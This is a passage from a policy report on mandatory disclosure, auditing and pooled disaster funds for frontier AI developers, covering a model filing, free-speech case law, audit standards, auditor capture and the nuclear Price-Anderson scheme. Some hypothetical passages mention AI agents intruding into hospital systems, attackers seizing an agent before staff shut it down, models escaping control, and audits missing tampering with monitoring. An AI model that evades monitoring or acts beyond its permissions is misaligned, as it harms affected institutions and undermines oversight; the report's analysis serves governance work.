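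Readers can also compare developers' assumptions. If one developer assumes that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks and another assumes 90%, the second expects ten times as many to get through. Critics could then ask both for their test results, which they could not do if the companies had only promised "appropriate safeguards".

The amount left unpaid still measures a company's wealth rather than its safety. A rich, reckless developer would leave less unpaid than a careful start-up in the same scenario, so readers would also need evidence about each company's safeguards. The yearly expected loss is best used to show how much the estimate changes with each assumption. It would be a poor basis for charging developers, because in the invented example a tenfold error in one probability would multiply the charge by six.

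## Deciding who must report, what, and to whom

A lawmaker who wants developers to report their exposure has to decide which companies must file, which office receives the filing, and how much of it the public sees. In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say.

### Who files

The simplest rule would cover only companies listed on a stock exchange, which already have the lawyers and auditors to comply. It would apply to Anthropic and Alphabet but not OpenAI, and would give other developers another reason to stay private.

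A threshold based on size avoids this problem. California's emissions law, SB 253, applies to private companies as well as public ones (California Political Review, *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight*, 2026). The business groups that sued over the law argued that the state should have limited reporting to public companies, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026), far more than a law for frontier developers would cover.

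The existing AI thresholds exempt a laboratory with plenty of investors' money but no revenue from the heavier duties in both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Such a laboratory could train a dangerous model and lose control of it before selling anything. A better threshold would combine 10²⁶ training calculations with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI spending. It should also count affiliated companies together, so that a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting itself up.

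### Where the filing goes

Securities filings carry heavy legal liability, and investors already read them. But private developers do not file them, and the materiality test leaves out most harm to third parties. A safety regulator can receive confidential information and demand corrections, though insurers, customers and voters would not see a confidential filing. A separate public statement would inform them, but nobody would have to act on it.

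One filing could serve all these readers. The developer would send the full version to a regulator, which would publish a short version under the parent company's name. Listed developers would repeat the public figures in their annual reports, as mine owners do with inspectors' citations. A state could require all of this except the disclosure in annual reports, which Congress or the SEC would have to require. New York's office is the best suited of those named in the state AI safety laws because it is part of a financial regulator.

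### A two-page model filing

The filing below puts facts on one page and estimates on the other.

**Page one: facts about the company**

1. *Company and models.* The parent company, each model above the threshold, and whether the model is in internal use, on sale or available to download.
2. *Means to pay.* Cash and short-term investments, and any money in a separate account for claims.
3. *Insurance.* The limit of each policy that could cover harm from AI, and its AI exclusions.
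4. *Indemnities.* The total of all capped promises to cover customers' losses, and the number with no cap.
5. *Incidents.* Each intrusion by the company's agents, loss of control over a model and theft of model weights, with the share of agent activity that the company monitored.
6. *Safety spending.* Money, staff and computing power for the full year, under the regulator's definition.
7. *Tests.* The dangerous abilities the company tested each model for, who ran the tests, and which abilities on the regulator's list it did not test.

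**Page two: estimates**

8. *Official scenarios.* For each scenario the regulator sets, the total loss, the amount the company could pay and the amount left unpaid.
9. *The company's own worst scenario.* A range of losses with the main assumptions, and a probability if the company has one.
10. *Extinction.* A description in words of how the company's systems might contribute, with no dollar figure.

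Anthropic could fill in the cash line now, but the safety spending line would take more work. The indemnity line matters because, according to Tomei and colleagues, AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. A developer could therefore take on a large obligation through its ordinary sales contracts.

A two-page filing cannot replace a developer's detailed safety records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document how they weigh one risk against another and why. It follows the example of aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires documentation that lets officials trace decisions throughout a program's life. An AI regulator could likewise ask for the records behind any line of the filing.

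### Who sees which part

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, summarizes a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto. The paper proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. One of its mechanisms is "differential disclosure", or tiered access, which gives different recipients different information.

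Suppose a developer's AI agent enters a hospital's computers through a flaw in widely used software. The public version of the incident report would give the developer, the model, the date and the type of harm. The regulator would also learn the hospital's name and how the agent got in. Vetted researchers could study the agent's logs once the software's maker had fixed the flaw. They would sign a confidentiality agreement but keep the right to publish their conclusions, so that the developer could not use the agreement to silence critics.

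The public version should also omit attack steps from its scenarios. An attacker would learn very little from "A week without power in one region, $40 billion," but could benefit from an explanation of which safeguard failed. A regulator that holds details of every developer's weaknesses also becomes a target itself. IAPS recommends giving governments the resources to protect and analyze what they receive, and a state that lacks those resources should ask for less detail.

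The trade-secret objection is weaker for most of the items. xAI raised it against AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, size and collection dates. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract". OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. xAI also argued that forcing a company to publish a trade secret takes its property without compensation. Tiered access should weaken that argument, because a secret that only the regulator sees keeps most of its commercial value.

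Some lines are still sensitive. A private company may reasonably want to hide its cash balance from competitors, and a published insurance limit shows claimants how much they might get. The public version could give both figures in broad bands, such as $10 billion to $25 billion.

IAPS also suggests removing developers' names from some damaging reports. That would encourage companies to share near misses, but it would be a poor rule for actual intrusions, because an anonymous count of them would put no pressure on any developer. The British emissions law seems to have worked because it tied an emissions total to a named company.

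### What the First Amendment allows

Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains the tests that courts apply when a law requires a company to disclose information. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would be adequate. Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, the disclosure must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer* and covers certain purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

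*Zauderer* concerned lawyers' advertisements for "no win, no fee" services. The Court held that a state may require an advertiser to disclose facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Courts have since disagreed about how far the rule extends. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied it to labels showing where meat came from, although the labels were not meant to correct misleading advertisements.

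A year later, the same court refused to apply it to financial reports. The D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* concerned minerals whose sale may finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Congress had ordered companies to investigate where their minerals came from, and some had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". According to the law firm Akin Gump, the manufacturers' free-speech claim challenged only that description.

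The D.C. Circuit struck the description down for several reasons. It limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also found no proof that the disclosure would help anyone in Congo. The SEC had estimated that companies would initially spend $3 billion to $4 billion, but conceded that it could not readily quantify the benefits. The law defined "conflict free," but the court held that this did not save the description, because otherwise the government could force companies to condemn their own products in words it chose. Judge Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the description gave investors and consumers truthful, factual information.

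A law that required developers to declare their models "not found to be free of catastrophic risk" would have the same defects. Its benefit would be hard to prove, and the company might sincerely disagree with the description.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to tell the state's attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these provisions compelled noncommercial speech and would likely fail strict scrutiny. It did not decide whether the state could require companies to submit their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. The court suggested that the state might instead ask for a sample of removed posts, without an explanation. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency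 Law (AB 587)*, objects that the judges admitted their alternatives might also be unconstitutional.

The lower court had applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and upheld the reporting requirement. A commentary from the think tank AEI called that misguided because *Zauderer* concerned lawyers' fee advertisements, a "radically different factual scenario". Drafters of an AI law should therefore not count on that test, even for a filing that goes only to a regulator.

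### The November 2026 climate ruling

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is the best guide to the model filing. The court let the state collect figures on companies' own emissions and the energy they buy. In a passage WilmerHale quotes, it wrote that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". It treated them as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment, lending and insurance.

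California also had evidence that such reporting works. The court credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8%, whereas the SEC had no comparable evidence on conflict minerals. No equivalent study exists for AI, so a legislature would do better to justify required disclosure by citing investors' need for information than by promising that it will prevent disasters.

SB 261, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk, failed because it asks for predictions. Morrison Foerster explains that a company would have to make judgments about future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and about how climate change should influence its strategy. The court considered these judgments to be subjective opinions on a politically contested subject. It thought the state could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

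The requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers failed for a different reason. The court thought these emissions were too remote from the reporting company and that companies would have to rely on unreliable data from third parties. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, called it "absurd" that a company could contract out its emissions and disclaim responsibility for them. AI developers could make a similar argument about remoteness, because a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid is also a third party. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own computers than for one that others have downloaded.

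The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court still has to decide the merits. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) gives 23 November as the deadline to ask for a rehearing, unless the court extended it. Supreme Court review is also possible. Judge Mark Bennett, who had sat on the *X Corp.* panel, dissented in part. He would have blocked both climate laws entirely, reasoning that a fact about a company doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. If a higher court agreed with him, much of the model filing's factual page could be blocked too.

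### Which items would survive

| Item | Closest precedent | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Models, means to pay, insurance, indemnities | A company's own emissions | Strong |
| Incidents | A company's own emissions | Strong, if the form asks what happened and not who was to blame |
| Safety spending | A company's own emissions | Fairly strong, if the definition is neutral |
| Tests | Training-data summaries | Fairly strong, but the xAI appeal is undecided |
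| Official scenarios | Partly emissions, partly SB 261 | Strong for the company's data; exposed where it must predict losses |
| Own worst scenario and probability | SB 261 | Weak |
| Extinction | SB 261 and the conflict-minerals description | Weakest |

The xAI case could soon clarify whether the law can require companies to disclose technical facts about their models. The company also claims that AB 2013 violates its freedom of speech. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends the law by comparing the summary it requires to an ingredient label. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges appeared skeptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November and cited the climate ruling. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training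 data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The ingredient-label comparison would also suit a list of tests, but not an estimate of how many people a product might kill.

Lawmakers can preserve part of the estimates page by having the regulator make the estimates instead of the developer. For a scenario in which hospital computers fail, the developer would report how many hospitals use its models and how much it could pay. The regulator would calculate the loss and publish it as the government's own figure. In the climate case, the court named state estimates as a less burdensome alternative to requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions.

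The law could let companies choose whether to disclose their own worst scenario and their statement on extinction, and give some legal protection to those that do. It should also put the two pages in separate sections that can each operate alone. A court could strike down all of SB 253, even though that law says the rest of it survives if one part is struck down.

### How the duty could misfire

Companies could fill the form with standard wording. Fixed fields make this harder, because "we maintain appropriate insurance" does not answer a question about a policy's limit. Blank fields should count as a failure to file, and a company should have to explain any figure that changed sharply from the previous year. Companies could still be vague in the two items that ask for a written description.

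Companies might also avoid looking for risks they would have to report. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A developer could do the same by not testing whether its model helps with biological weapons. The model filing therefore includes untested abilities and the share of agent activity that is monitored. Admitting a gap may still be easier than closing it, so the regulator should also be able to order a minimum set of tests. Such an order would regulate conduct more than speech, and should be easier to defend against a free-speech claim than a disclosure requirement.

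Victims could use the filing against the company in court. Suppose a company reports that testers got past its safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts and releases the model anyway, and an attacker then uses the same method. The filing would help show that the company knew of the weakness.

But staying silent does not protect a careless company either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. They also cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers on nuclear security, which found that thorough records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. These benefits go to companies whose records show care, so a developer that expects its records to look bad will still resist.

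IAPS proposes a safe harbour from liability arising from what companies report. A broad version would be dangerous, because a developer could disclose a serious flaw and then escape paying for the harm it caused. A narrower version would stop victims from using the company's estimates of loss or probability as an admission of fault, but let them use the underlying facts, such as test results and logs. It would not protect statements the company knew were false. Companies most need reassurance about their estimates, and this protection could be their reward for volunteering them.

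With a size threshold, companies can't avoid the duty by staying private. To keep them from avoiding it by moving abroad, the duty should cover any company that offers its models in the jurisdiction, whatever its nationality. SB 253 would be a poor template for this because, according to WilmerHale, it covers only US entities that do business in California. Most developers would not give up customers in California, the world's fourth-largest economy, to avoid a two-page form. A foreign company that only gives its models away might ignore the duty, and a state would have little power to make it comply.

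### Penalties

The table shows the most a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue might owe for filing a required report a year late. It treats the delay as one violation, except where the fine accrues daily.

| Law | Maximum fine | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 261 (blocked) | $50,000 a year | $50,000 |
| California SB 253 | $500,000 per reporting year | $500,000 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
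| California AB 587, on social media (partly blocked) | $15,000 per violation per day | About $5.5 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per day | $365 million |

The figure for SB 261 comes from Gibson Dunn (2025), which represents the business groups. A daily fine suits a missing report because the total grows until the company files. A fine based on revenue works better for a false report, since the company may have gained everything it wanted from the lie on the first day. IAPS recommends penalties for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, so that a company could not escape a penalty by keeping its managers ignorant.

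Even the largest fines in the table may be smaller than what a company would lose by reporting honestly. Mine owners' shares fell by an average of 0.41% after a notice of imminent danger. The same fall would take about $6 billion off a developer worth $1.5 trillion, many times what it would owe for filing a year late. Executives would have less reason to leave out incidents to protect the share price if they had to certify the incident list and could face a personal penalty for knowingly omitting something.

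IAPS also suggests a bond-like arrangement for a voluntary scheme, in which developers pay in advance and get their money back in stages if they report in good faith. A regulator could adapt the idea by holding a deposit from each developer. If a report was late, the regulator would already have the money and would not have to sue to collect it.

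## Having the report audited

Penalties for false reports only work if somebody can tell a false report from an honest one. Auditors do this for company accounts, which contain many estimates, but they would lack some of their best evidence when checking an estimate of a future AI catastrophe. They are also usually hired by the company they are checking.

### How auditors test an estimate

The international standard ISA 540 and its American counterpart, AS 2501, set out how auditors check estimates. For example, a company that has sold a million phones and expects to repair 3% of them under warranty, at $100 each, records a provision of $3 million. The auditors ask whether the company's method makes sense, compare its data with sales records and repair invoices, and compare the 3% with the failure rates of earlier phones.

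Auditors can also make their own estimate or check the company's estimate against later events. If they expect 3% to 4% of the phones to fail, their range is $3 million to $4 million, and the company's figure falls just inside it. But if customers have already returned 5% of the phones by the time the auditors sign their report, the provision is clearly too low.

Auditors must also look for management bias, meaning a series of judgments that each seem reasonable but all favour the company. A warranty estimate at the bottom of the range proves little by itself, but it is more suspicious if the company has also chosen the lowest plausible figures for its lawsuits and unpaid bills. ISA 540 requires auditors to compare past estimates with what later happened, which shows whether managers are regularly too optimistic.

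Auditors can audit an estimate even if its range is wide. Under ISA 540, the auditors' own range may be several times the amount they would normally consider material, in which case they look closely at how the company explains the uncertainty. The bigger problem with auditing an estimate of AI catastrophe risk is that auditors have no earlier estimates to compare with outcomes, and they must sign before they know whether a catastrophe will happen.

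### Reasonable and limited assurance

An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditors test records and controls, then state that in their opinion the accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance they do less work, mostly questioning managers and looking for inconsistent figures. They conclude only that they have seen nothing to suggest a material error.

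Suppose a developer reports that 900 hospitals use its models. For limited assurance, the auditors might ask how staff counted the hospitals and compare the total with last year's. For reasonable assurance, they would also check a sample of contracts and test the system that produced the count. These extra steps could catch a mistake in that system that the limited review missed.

Most companies that have their sustainability reports checked pay for limited assurance. California's SB 253 requires limited assurance on emissions at first and the higher level, reasonable assurance, from 2030. The EU has dropped its plan to move to reasonable assurance.

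Accountants treat forecasts even more cautiously. Under another international standard, ISAE 3400, they give limited assurance on the assumptions and an opinion on whether the forecast follows from them, and they warn that actual results are likely to differ. A report like this would suit a catastrophe scenario. But the former accountant who proposed the scheme wanted citizens to see that a big audit firm had checked the figure, and many of them could easily assume that the firm had confirmed the size of the danger.

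### Checking one invented claim

Suppose a developer reports that "our uninsured loss from a severe cyber incident is $40 to $60 billion". In its scenario, 20,000 businesses use the developer's AI agent and an attacker takes control of it. The developer expects the attacker to reach 10% of those businesses, or 2,000, before staff shut the agent down. It expects each of the 2,000 to lose between $21 million and $31 million. The total is $42 billion to $62 billion, from which the developer subtracts $2 billion of insurance.

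An accountant can check the insurance by reading the policies and asking the insurers to confirm them. If a policy worth $500 million turns out to exclude claims from generative AI, the uninsured loss rises to between $40.5 billion and $60.5 billion.

The accountant can also read the contracts in which the developer promises to cover customers' losses. If each promise is capped at $5 million, the developer would owe the 2,000 affected customers at most $10 billion under those contracts. The courts would decide whether it owed the rest of their losses. The phrase "our uninsured loss" therefore covers both money the developer has promised to pay and losses that customers might have to bear themselves, and the auditors should make the developer report the two separately.

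Checking the 10% requires a technical evaluator. Testers could try to take over a copy of the agent and measure how far they got before the developer's monitoring caught them. If they reached 20% of the businesses, the uninsured loss would double to between $82.5 billion and $122.5 billion. The accountant's correction changed the estimate by only about 1%, so a thorough audit by accountants alone could still miss the error that mattered most. The testers' result would be a minimum, since a more skilled attacker might get further.

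The claim gives no probability. If the developer added one, such as 1 in 1,000 a year, nobody could verify it.

| Part of the claim | Who can check it | Evidence | Suitable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion of insurance | Accountant | Policies and insurers' confirmations | Reasonable |
| Promises to customers | Accountant, with a lawyer | Signed contracts | Reasonable for the caps; none for future lawsuits |
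| 20,000 businesses | Accountant | Contracts and billing records | Reasonable |
| 10% reached | Technical evaluator | Attack tests and monitoring logs | Limited |
| Loss per business | Specialist in insurance losses | Past cyberattacks and outages | Limited |
| Chance of the incident | Nobody | No outcomes to compare it with | None |

Financial auditors already use outside specialists, for example to value property, but they remain responsible for the overall opinion. A separate conclusion on each line of the report would be more useful than one opinion on the total, because readers could see that the auditors had verified the company's insurance but not its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

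### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outside experts use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. It describes four levels of assurance, and at the higher levels auditors see more and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
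|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible already |
| 2: moderate | Partial access to the systems' inner workings; logs, safety documents and incident records; staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
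| 3: high | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, over several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous access, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and some other professions would not call this an audit. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Only the third and fourth levels are designed to catch deliberate deception.

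The proposal covers whole companies because an audit of one product can be correct and still mislead. For example, a developer's main chatbot might have strong safeguards while an internal research model has weaker safeguards and broader permissions. Results can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. In the invented claim, the 10% figure would need retesting whenever the developer altered its monitoring, and an annual audit might not be frequent enough for that.

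Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access, because auditors could leak a model's weights or details of its weaknesses. Companies considering a merger solve a similar problem with "clean teams", who see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Software also exists that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

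The cost and readiness estimates are rough guesses, and several contributors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from mandatory audits. The proposal also includes no check on whether a developer could pay for a disaster. The closest it comes is recommending that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

### What the audit rules cover

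| Rule | What the auditor checks | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the result | Financial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance with the law's main safety duties | Developer | Officials and the public, with redactions | Indirectly at most |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required; the state sets standards for auditors | The client, if it wants an audit | SB 813 does not require publication | No |
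| FRONTIER Act bill: annual audit | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer | Officials and the public, with redactions | No |
| FRONTIER Act bill: licensed verifier | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | Developer chooses from licensed firms | Officials in full; the public with redactions | Size of the harm, but not ability to pay |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | Company | Board committee | No |

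Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer can decline to rehire an auditor it finds too strict. It could be fined up to $1 million for its first missed audit, about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for a level 2 audit.

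The Illinois law gives auditors access to unredacted documents but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. This could conflict with the law's requirement that auditors follow generally accepted auditing standards, because financial auditors must keep records detailed enough for another auditor to follow their work. Even when state officials ask for access to the report, the developer may redact what they see.

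The Illinois audit could indirectly cover financial exposure, because it checks compliance with a whole section of the law, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer voluntarily published the $40 billion to $60 billion estimate, its auditor would arguably have to consider whether the figure was misleading, a question the developer would avoid by publishing no estimate.

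California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to write standards for approving "independent verification organizations", which developers do not have to hire. The approved firms must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but not on what they found at each client. A developer sued for causing harm can use an audit as evidence in its defence, although the audit does not settle the case. This gives careful companies a reason to pay for an audit and careless ones a reason to look for a lenient auditor. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

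The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to say so. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

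The verifier would have wide access to records, staff and systems, as auditors do at the higher levels of Brundage and colleagues' scheme. But from level 3 upwards, that scheme requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, whereas the bill leaves it to the developer to hire the verifier. The verifier would assess how large a catastrophe could be, but would not have to check the developer's insurance or cash.

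The White House accord is the weakest of these rules because it is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work with an "external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls "are operating as intended", and a committee of its board will receive the reports. The quoted wording does not mention publishing them.

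Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The companies will meet to develop their own standards. Trump called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company could probably keep its promise by hiring a testing firm for a few weeks, which would be closer to level 1 than to the ongoing checks in the FRONTIER Act.

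### When the client pays

Some financial auditors and credit-rating agencies have been lenient with the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from its Enron work.

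Consulting fees are a less certain cause of bad audits than the Enron case suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied financially troubled American companies in 2002 and found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. But an auditor that does no consulting can still fear losing the audit.

Before 2008, rating agencies were under similar pressure from the banks that paid them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. The agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers would default at once if house prices fell across the country. Independent agencies using the same models could have made the same mistake, so removing conflicts of interest would not by itself make an estimate of AI losses accurate.

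An earlier change in who paid for ratings gives cleaner evidence. In the early 1970s, bond issuers paid Moody's, while investors paid its rival Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match. Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so differences in risk are unlikely to explain the gap.

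### Remedies for auditor capture

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, so the researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or that its financial controls were weak. But inspection has not made audits reliable. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, although the inspectors choose many riskier audits.

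Auditors can also cheat on inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after the SEC found that former staff had used leaked information about which audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and it would have to keep its inspection plans secret. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department revoke verifiers' licences, and GAO would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

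Rotating auditors stops them from treating one client as a permanent source of income. American law requires the lead audit partner to change every five years, and the EU requires a new audit firm after ten, with some extensions. Italy has required listed companies to change firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that the quality of audited profits there was lower in a new auditor's first three years than later, probably because the auditor was still learning the client's business. Rotation could be even harder in AI, where few firms have the necessary skills and the systems change faster than an auditor can learn them.

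The strongest evidence favours not letting companies choose their own auditors. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

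Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the random assignment contributed on its own.

A regulator could use the same method for the parts of an AI report that a second team can check, such as the share of businesses that testers reached in the invented claim. It would work less well for a loss estimate, because there is no true value to measure. No rule in the table has the regulator assign the auditor. But the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat if a different firm did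 it.

Making auditors liable for bad work should discourage it, but it can also drive them out of the market. In 2010, Congress removed a legal protection for rating agencies whose ratings appeared in securities filings. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings, new sales of some securities stalled, and the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. The greater legal risk also made agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings after the law passed.

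The FRONTIER Act, at the other extreme, would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would lose little compensation, because a firm that charges a few million dollars for its work could not pay for $40 billion of damage. But a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence. Germany takes a middle course for financial auditors by capping what they owe for ordinary negligence. A cap of several times the verifier's annual fee would make carelessness expensive while keeping the work insurable.

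## How existing industry funds for disasters are financed and managed

An audit can show that a company could not pay for a disaster, but it does not provide the money. In several US industries, companies have to share the cost of disasters through a pooled fund. Some of these funds collect money in advance. Others bill the surviving companies after a disaster, which costs those companies less in quiet years but depends on their being able to pay right after a disaster.

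### How the nuclear system pays victims

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not invest in reactors without protection from lawsuits. A Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without that protection, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). Initially, private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage and the government covered the next $500 million. Victims could recover no more than the combined $560 million.

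*H.R. 8631* (Cannon, 1975), a White House memo to President Ford, described a bill that would gradually move the burden of paying for reactor accidents from the government to private sources. The bill introduced retrospective premiums, which all reactor owners owe only after an accident at any one of their reactors. Congress set the first premium at $2 million to $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the owners could together owe $400 million. These premiums and $160 million of private insurance replaced the government's share.

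Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explain the current system, in which money for victims comes from these sources in order:

1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.
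2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. If that is still not enough, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor.
4. Above a total of about $16.3 billion, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

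If a reactor accident did $5 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would split the other $4.5 billion. They would owe about $47 million per reactor, regardless of how well each reactor was run. A company with 20 reactors would owe almost $950 million, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant.

Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year. They could cover the $5 billion accident in two years, but an accident that used up the whole second layer would take seven years. To pay victims sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for money or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury and repay the loan from later premiums. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC can also guarantee the premiums of an owner that defaults, then recover the money through a claim on the owner's reactor and revenues.

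The system worked well in its largest test so far, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They eventually paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses. But no accident has used the second layer, so nobody knows how readily the owners of 95 reactors would pay.

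Testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002 warned that one accident could lead to shutdowns across the nuclear industry, leaving reactor owners without the revenue to pay the premiums they would then owe. Two years later, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance rules for reactors owned by limited liability companies, a legal form that can protect a parent company from a subsidiary's debts.

### Whether the nuclear cap is a subsidy

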